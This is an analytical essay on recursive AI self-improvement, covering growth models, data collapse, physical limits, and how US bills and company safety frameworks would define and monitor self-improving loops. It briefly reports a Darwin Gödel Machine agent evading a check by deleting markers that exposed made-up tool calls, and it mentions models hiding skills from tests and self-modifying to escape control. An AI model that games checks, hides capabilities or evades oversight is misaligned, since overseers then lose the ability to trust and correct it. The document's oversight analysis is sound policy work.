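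Their data consist of 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two models and got opposite answers. The first uses raw computing power as the input and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labour a good substitute for computing power. The second instead uses the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

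The models' results differ because computing power became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth and the largest models need 100 times as many calculations, an experiment at that size costs ten times as much. Over the same period, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. The first model uses the price of a calculation, which fell, so the increased spending suggests that computing can replace labour. Because the second model uses the price of a large experiment, which rose, the same spending suggests that the companies couldn't do without computing.

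Neither result is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of large experiments at the same value for every company and year. It also puts training computing on both sides of the second regression, which may partly explain why the model fits so well. They acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

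The underlying disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Forethought argues that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This argument holds if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed size. But if the largest models grow more powerful and only experiments on models about as powerful are informative, better software doesn't increase the number of useful experiments.

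Forethought also points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This reduces the computing power that experiments need, but in Whitfill and Wu's model a fixed thousandfold reduction doesn't change whether there is an explosion. To change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large models from small ones.

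AI researchers could also waste fewer experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 saved computing power in TasteVal, which offers some support for this, but those experiments ran on a single chip, so they don't show whether the same savings are possible at the scale of the largest models. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this more directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover. They also propose checking whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, but only a few organisations could afford the largest runs.

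Retraining also causes delay. If training efficiency doubles, a company can finish a three-month run in six weeks or train a better model in the same three months, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Forethought thinks progress could still accelerate if companies used some of each gain to shorten training. Improvements to a harness need no retraining, though a frozen model limits how much they can improve the system.

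### How close the loop is to accelerating

Cunningham and colleagues allow for more than one feedback path. Better algorithms can make further discoveries easier or harder, and they also make AI more capable, which speeds up research. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, with human labour and computing power held fixed.

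To see how the paths combine, suppose a 1% improvement directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.2% and makes AI 0.8% more capable. If each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.75%, the total effect is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8%, and growth slows down. If each 1% gain speeds up discovery by 1.25% instead, the total is 1.2% and growth accelerates. The real figures could also fall later, for instance if AI ran short of computing power or good data.

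In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that acceleration can sustain itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents came out, and found ample evidence that it had been rising. The 9% relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which tend to be too high. But even if the 9% is correct, AI could still be speeding up research a great deal, because the 15% threshold is for acceleration that continues without more people or computers.

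Burtsev's ratio χ*a*/σ compares the same two forces, where σ is again the rate at which progress gets harder. Gains amplify when the ratio is above 1. In his model, a bigger budget speeds up research without changing the ratio, so rapid progress isn't evidence that a company has crossed that threshold.

Burtsev also shows how a loop can cross the threshold and later fall back below it. In his scenarios, more of each gain reaches the next system as AI becomes more capable, but progress gets steeply harder as capability approaches the limit of current methods. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to that limit and artificial superintelligence (ASI) four-fifths of the way.

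| Strength of feedback, *a* | Highest ratio reached | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The table's figures aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose the first row to match surveys that put AGI around 2050 and has no measurements of *a*. The table is more useful for comparing what happens on each side of the threshold. With *a* at 0.5, gains never amplify, but feedback still brings ASI forward by about 22 years. With *a* at 3, the ratio is above 1 only briefly and falls below 1 again well before AGI, but the system keeps the lead it gained. A new research method could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

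The threshold may also apply to the whole industry rather than to one company. Suppose a one-point gain at either of two laboratories leads to a further 0.7 points at that laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory's gains would shrink every round if it worked alone, but together the two produce 1.1 further points for every point gained, so the gains grow. Measurements inside a single company could therefore miss a loop that runs through published papers and shared tools.

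### Thorstad and diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) disputes the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement and cause a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions", and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism.

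Economic history gives this scepticism some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors that steady progress has required ever more research. If AI research follows the same pattern, progress will slow at a laboratory that keeps its research effort fixed.

But an AI laboratory's research effort wouldn't be fixed, because better software gives it more researchers. Semiconductors show why this matters. According to Forethought, the cost of computing power has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, although that figure may be somewhat too high. So *r* was far above 1 even though progress kept getting harder. Progress would have accelerated if cheaper chips had automatically produced a proportionate increase in research. Cheaper chips didn't do that, and much of the extra spending went on expensive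 experiments that more researchers alone couldn't replace.

Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out acceleration. Thorstad's objection is much stronger against anyone who assumes proportionality or expects growth to accelerate without limit. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption. They expect other constraints to flatten growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity, but they say nobody knows where the flattening would begin.

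A loop that slows down could still produce large gains first. At *r* = 0.7, software would improve 47-fold in the first year if the first doubling takes one month. Forethought also considers *r* = 0.9 with an initial doubling time of three days. Software would then double about 30 times in the first year, which is roughly five years of progress at the rate Forethought estimated for 2025. The second year would bring about a year and a half of progress at that same rate.

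Much of a 47-fold improvement on this scale may come from running more copies, so it doesn't imply a 47-fold gain in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues note that if each equal step in capability takes exponentially more effective compute, exponential growth in compute gives only linear growth in capability. Thorstad could therefore be right that AI won't quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, even if *r* is above 1 for a while.

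### Training on self-generated data

The models above assume that a laboratory can turn research into better AI, but the laboratory also needs something for the AI to learn from. Training new models on an earlier model's output can make them worse. Chen and colleagues list model collapse, loss of diversity and feedback loops that reinforce mistakes among the typical failures of self-improvement.

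Sampling alone can cause some of this damage. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts a model writes, and its successor learns only from 1,000 of those texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the successor never learns it. If every generation trains this way and copies the frequencies it sees, the fact has about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations, after which no later model can recover it from its predecessor's output.

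A loop that trains only on its own unfiltered output will probably decline, because even a better learning algorithm can't recover a fact that has disappeared from the data. But AI companies can keep the original data and check new data before using it. If a model writes 100 proofs and a proof checker accepts five, training on those five can make the next model better at finding proofs, because the checker adds information about which attempts were right. Experiments and interaction with the outside world can also add new information, and none of this requires a person in the loop.

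The advantage is much smaller when the output can't be checked reliably. Chen and colleagues cite research in which language models without outside feedback mostly failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made their answers worse. In a closed loop, progress at writing faster code could therefore accelerate while progress at choosing research problems remains small.

Ho and Whitfill consider the related possibility that much of what looks like algorithmic progress has come from better data. If so, more work on algorithms would produce less progress than the estimates of *r* suggest. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting instead that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data.

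### Physical limits

No physical process can accelerate forever. Signals take time to cross a chip, and a fixed amount of hardware can perform only so many calculations a second. Chalmers accepted that physics rules out infinite growth, but saw little reason to think human intelligence is close to the physical limits.

The human brain provides a rough estimate of how much more efficient AI training could become. Forethought uses an estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain, which comes to around 10²⁴ over about 30 years of growing up. By early 2025, companies were using close to 10²⁶ operations to train their most powerful models. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be about a hundredfold improvement, or between six and seven doublings. At *r* = 2 and a first doubling of 30 days, that would take about three months. The comparison is loose, because estimates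 of the brain's computing power are uncertain and evolution did some of the brain's training in advance. Still, it is a reason to doubt that software will reach its limits as soon as AI can do its own research.

Power and construction could limit progress much sooner than the laws of physics. In one of Burtsev's examples, ASI needs 100 times as much effective compute as AGI, and the supply grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. If the world has eight times the compute that AGI needs when AGI arrives, it will have enough for ASI about 10 years later. If it has only twice as much, it will take nearly 16 years. Software in his third scenario would be ready after 11.8 years, so hardware would delay ASI only in the second case.

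Hardware limits of this kind can restrict how much capability a company can use even while its software research is accelerating. They don't rule out a software-only explosion, since better software can reduce the computing power a given capability needs. But it would have to do so faster than new capabilities increase the demand for computing power.

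## How laws and company safety rules define the line

Researchers can't yet tell whether a closed loop would speed up, but some American lawmakers already want to ban one. The leading AI companies have promised extra precautions as they get closer to one. Lawmakers and companies both need wording that separates recursive self-improvement from engineers using AI tools. Some of their rules are based on what an AI system could do, others on how much human work it replaces or how fast a company is progressing.

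### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill includes penalties of up to 20 years in prison and is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

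*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, sets a fairly low bar for superintelligence. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The superintelligence bill proposed by Sanders and Casar does not define recursive self-improvement. The term appears in it only once, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill relies on six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll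 Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of the six characteristics, even inside a company.

The Darwin Gödel Machine seems to have at least one of these traits, since its agents rewrote their own Python code for 80 rounds. The self-modification trait, read literally, would also cover EURISKO. A defence lawyer could argue that a trait counts only if it could lead to superintelligence in the system in question, and that a $22,000 experiment with a frozen model could not. This argument might succeed, but "could lead to" is an easy condition to meet, and people who fear self-improvement loops would say that they start with small experiments.

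A company whose engineers use AI to write code is a harder case, because the first trait depends on what a system can do, not on how its owner uses it. A bank that used a model only to write accounting software would still possess a banned system if the model could automate AI research.

Automating "the process" of research could mean automating all of it or only part of it. If it means all of it, no system described so far qualifies, because people still choose most of the problems. If any part is enough, the trait covers every good coding model and arguably some much older software. "Greatly accelerate" is also unclear. Kwa's calculation for Anthropic gave an overall speed-up of 1.5 to 1.8 times, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as "greatly".

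An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, is narrower and addresses self-modification mainly as a way of escaping human control. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* paraphrases the bill as requiring a federal programme to assess systems that can operate alone for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially "self-modify to circumvent human control".

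| Wording | Darwin Gödel Machine | Company whose engineers use AI to write code |
|---|---|---|
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research (2026) | Probably covered | Covered if its model could do this, whatever the company uses it for |
| Can modify its own functions (2026) | Covered | Not covered by ordinary coding alone |
| Autonomous, as capable as people in most domains, and potentially able to escape control by self-modifying (2025) | Not covered | Probably not covered |

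One Darwin Gödel Machine agent evaded a check in a small way by removing the markers that exposed made-up tool calls. But the best agent solved only half of a set of programming tasks, so it was far below human level in most domains.

### The objection that the bill bans today's AI

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw models the leading companies have already built, citing the sponsors' September press release. The release claimed that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is very close to the first precursor trait. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

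Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. His statement addresses the objection that the bill would stop AI altogether, but not the objection that it covers the most capable models now in use. The sponsors may not consider that coverage a fault. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office described the bill's aim in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* as stopping companies from building "machines humans cannot control", and Sanders told the Associated Press that it doesn't take a genius to say "slow it down".

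Some people who share the sponsors' worries think the bill goes too far. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause lasting years, but objects to a permanent ban that applies only in the United States. He was responding to the 3 September announcement, nearly three weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill in a personal capacity or through a joint statement.

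In November, Casar proposed a narrower ban. He posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican support. Asked how the ban would work, he referred to the larger bill, which leaves the main problem of defining RSI unsolved. A bill that bans only RSI would need a definition even more than the larger bill does, because it would not also ban superintelligence. If it used the larger bill's first precursor trait, it could be much shorter and still cover the same coding models.

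Representative Ro Khanna of California planned a third bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) describes it as a ban, with criminal penalties, on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) calls it a temporary ban on "recursive AI". "Self-improving" is broader than "recursive" because it also covers first-order improvement.

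### What the companies' thresholds measure

AI companies have written their own definitions in safety frameworks, policies that commit them to stronger precautions once a model reaches a given level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their frameworks more than once, so a company's definition may differ between versions.

| Framework | Threshold for AI research | What it measures |
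|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company | Replacement of staff |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate happen in one | Speed |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Labour added |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, as shown by a superhuman AI research scientist or by a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Autonomy or speed |
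| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | AI has been used to make progress about twice as fast as in 2020–2024 | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | AI can replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Replacement of staff |

The thresholds for autonomy and staff replacement roughly match the closed-loop claim, and the thresholds for speed roughly match the acceleration claim. None of them directly tests the feedback claim, which is that each model is better than the last at improving AI. A company could replace a whole research team with AI and still find that its next model was no better at research.

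The speed thresholds are also far apart. A company progressing three times as fast as it did before 2025 would far exceed Google DeepMind's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. Bigger budgets can also speed up progress, as Tadepalli argued about Anthropic. Google DeepMind's wording partly deals with this by requiring that AI was used to produce the acceleration, but someone still has to work out how much of it came from AI.

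Waiting to observe a speed-up also means detecting it late. If a company's pace doubles on 1 January and it needs six months of data to be sure, by July it will have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate. OpenAI requires the faster pace to last several months, which makes a false alarm less likely but delays a true one. Its other test, whether an AI system is a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning.

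Anthropic's threshold can apply to a speed-up the company expects as well as one it has observed. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not its observations of current ones. METR had published its estimate five days earlier, but that estimate used a later baseline than Anthropic's threshold does.

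A threshold based on expectations gives people more time to prepare, but outsiders can't easily check an expectation. A company that wanted to avoid extra precautions could forecast slower progress. Anthropic instead predicted fast progress, in a document where misleading investors carries legal risk, which makes the prediction more credible than one in a blog post. But many investors hope to hear about fast progress, which may give a company a reason to predict it.

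Casar objects to leaving such decisions to companies at all. He said voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal rule that needs no definition of recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November 2026, he suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause, but his plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training.

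The wait applies before a new model can be used to help build the next one. Engineers could keep using the previous model, so ordinary AI-assisted coding would continue. If a company makes one much stronger model every six months, stopping all work during the wait would make each generation take a third to a half longer. The actual delay would be smaller because work would continue.

A mandatory wait would slow a fast loop far more. With a 60-day wait, a laboratory that could otherwise produce a new generation every five days would need at least 65 days for each. It could complete at most about six generations a year, or about four with a 90-day wait, however fast its research became. Evaluators would also have more time to find flaws before a model could pass them on to the next generation.

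The phrase "much stronger" is difficult because a company could split one large improvement into ten small ones and never trigger the wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor. They would also have to decide whether the rule covers harnesses. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved without any new model, so a rule about models alone would not have covered it.

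Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. The criticism has some force against the plan's fixed costs, since a large company can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small one. It is weaker against the wait, which would mostly delay whoever is ahead and give rivals time to catch up. That creates a different problem if some rivals are in countries without the rule.

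### What an inspector could observe

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Without a way to check compliance, each company or country would have to trust its rivals. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would have the new department work with the State Department to seek such an agreement.

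Inspectors could use several kinds of evidence, each with a different blind spot:

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, power use and computing records | Whether a large training run is under way | Harness changes, and who chose the experiment |
| Logs of proposed, tested and installed changes | Which steps wait for a person | Whether that person understood the change |
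| Capability scores over many months | Whether progress is speeding up | The cause |
| The same research problems given to old and new models | Whether newer models are better at research | Skills that small tests don't measure, or that a model hides |

Large training runs are the easiest to monitor because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. A limit on training computation would therefore be fairly practical to enforce, but it wouldn't limit improvement for long. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a run at the same limit in two years would achieve what takes nine times as much computation today. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and it would gradually apply to smaller companies and universities too.

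Such a limit would also do little about loops like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, which need no large training run. To check such a loop, an inspector would have to see its code and the records of its changes. The records could show whether the loop waits for human approval, but reviewers may barely check what they approve. A reviewer who approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each. Inspectors could look at how long reviews take and how often reviewers reject a change, or plant a few faulty changes and count how many the reviewers approve.

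The most direct evidence of recursion would come from the last row, and an inspector could collect it with a test like TasteVal. Such a test requires access to unreleased models but not to the company's own research, so companies might be less inclined to keep the results secret than Anthropic was with METR's evidence.

### Catching the loop early without banning ordinary work

In its early stages, a self-improving laboratory looks much like any other company with good coding tools. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. A rule that applied once the share reached 1% would cover a laboratory that had automated a few routine tests. Raising the threshold to 90% would exempt nearly all ordinary work, but Anthropic would reach it in little more than a year at the average pace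 of those five months, or sooner if the share grew faster as models improved.

How broad a definition can reasonably be depends on the consequences for the people it covers. Facing prison for possessing a coding tool that might count as a precursor is far worse than having to write a short report about it. The 2026 bill combines a broad definition with criminal penalties. The 2025 bill, as reproduced on Congress.wiki, would mainly create a testing programme to recommend containment measures and help Congress assess whether AI systems could escape human oversight. Under that bill, a mistake about which systems to test would do much less damage.

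Lawmakers could set more than one threshold. A company might have to report once AI does a tenth of its research without close supervision, admit inspectors once that share reaches a third, and get permission before letting AI choose, test and install changes to the company's most capable models without human approval. The fractions are illustrative, but steps like these would give regulators early information without treating all AI-assisted engineering as suspect. They would also give companies a reason to undercount the work their AI does alone, so inspectors would need to calculate the share themselves from the logs.
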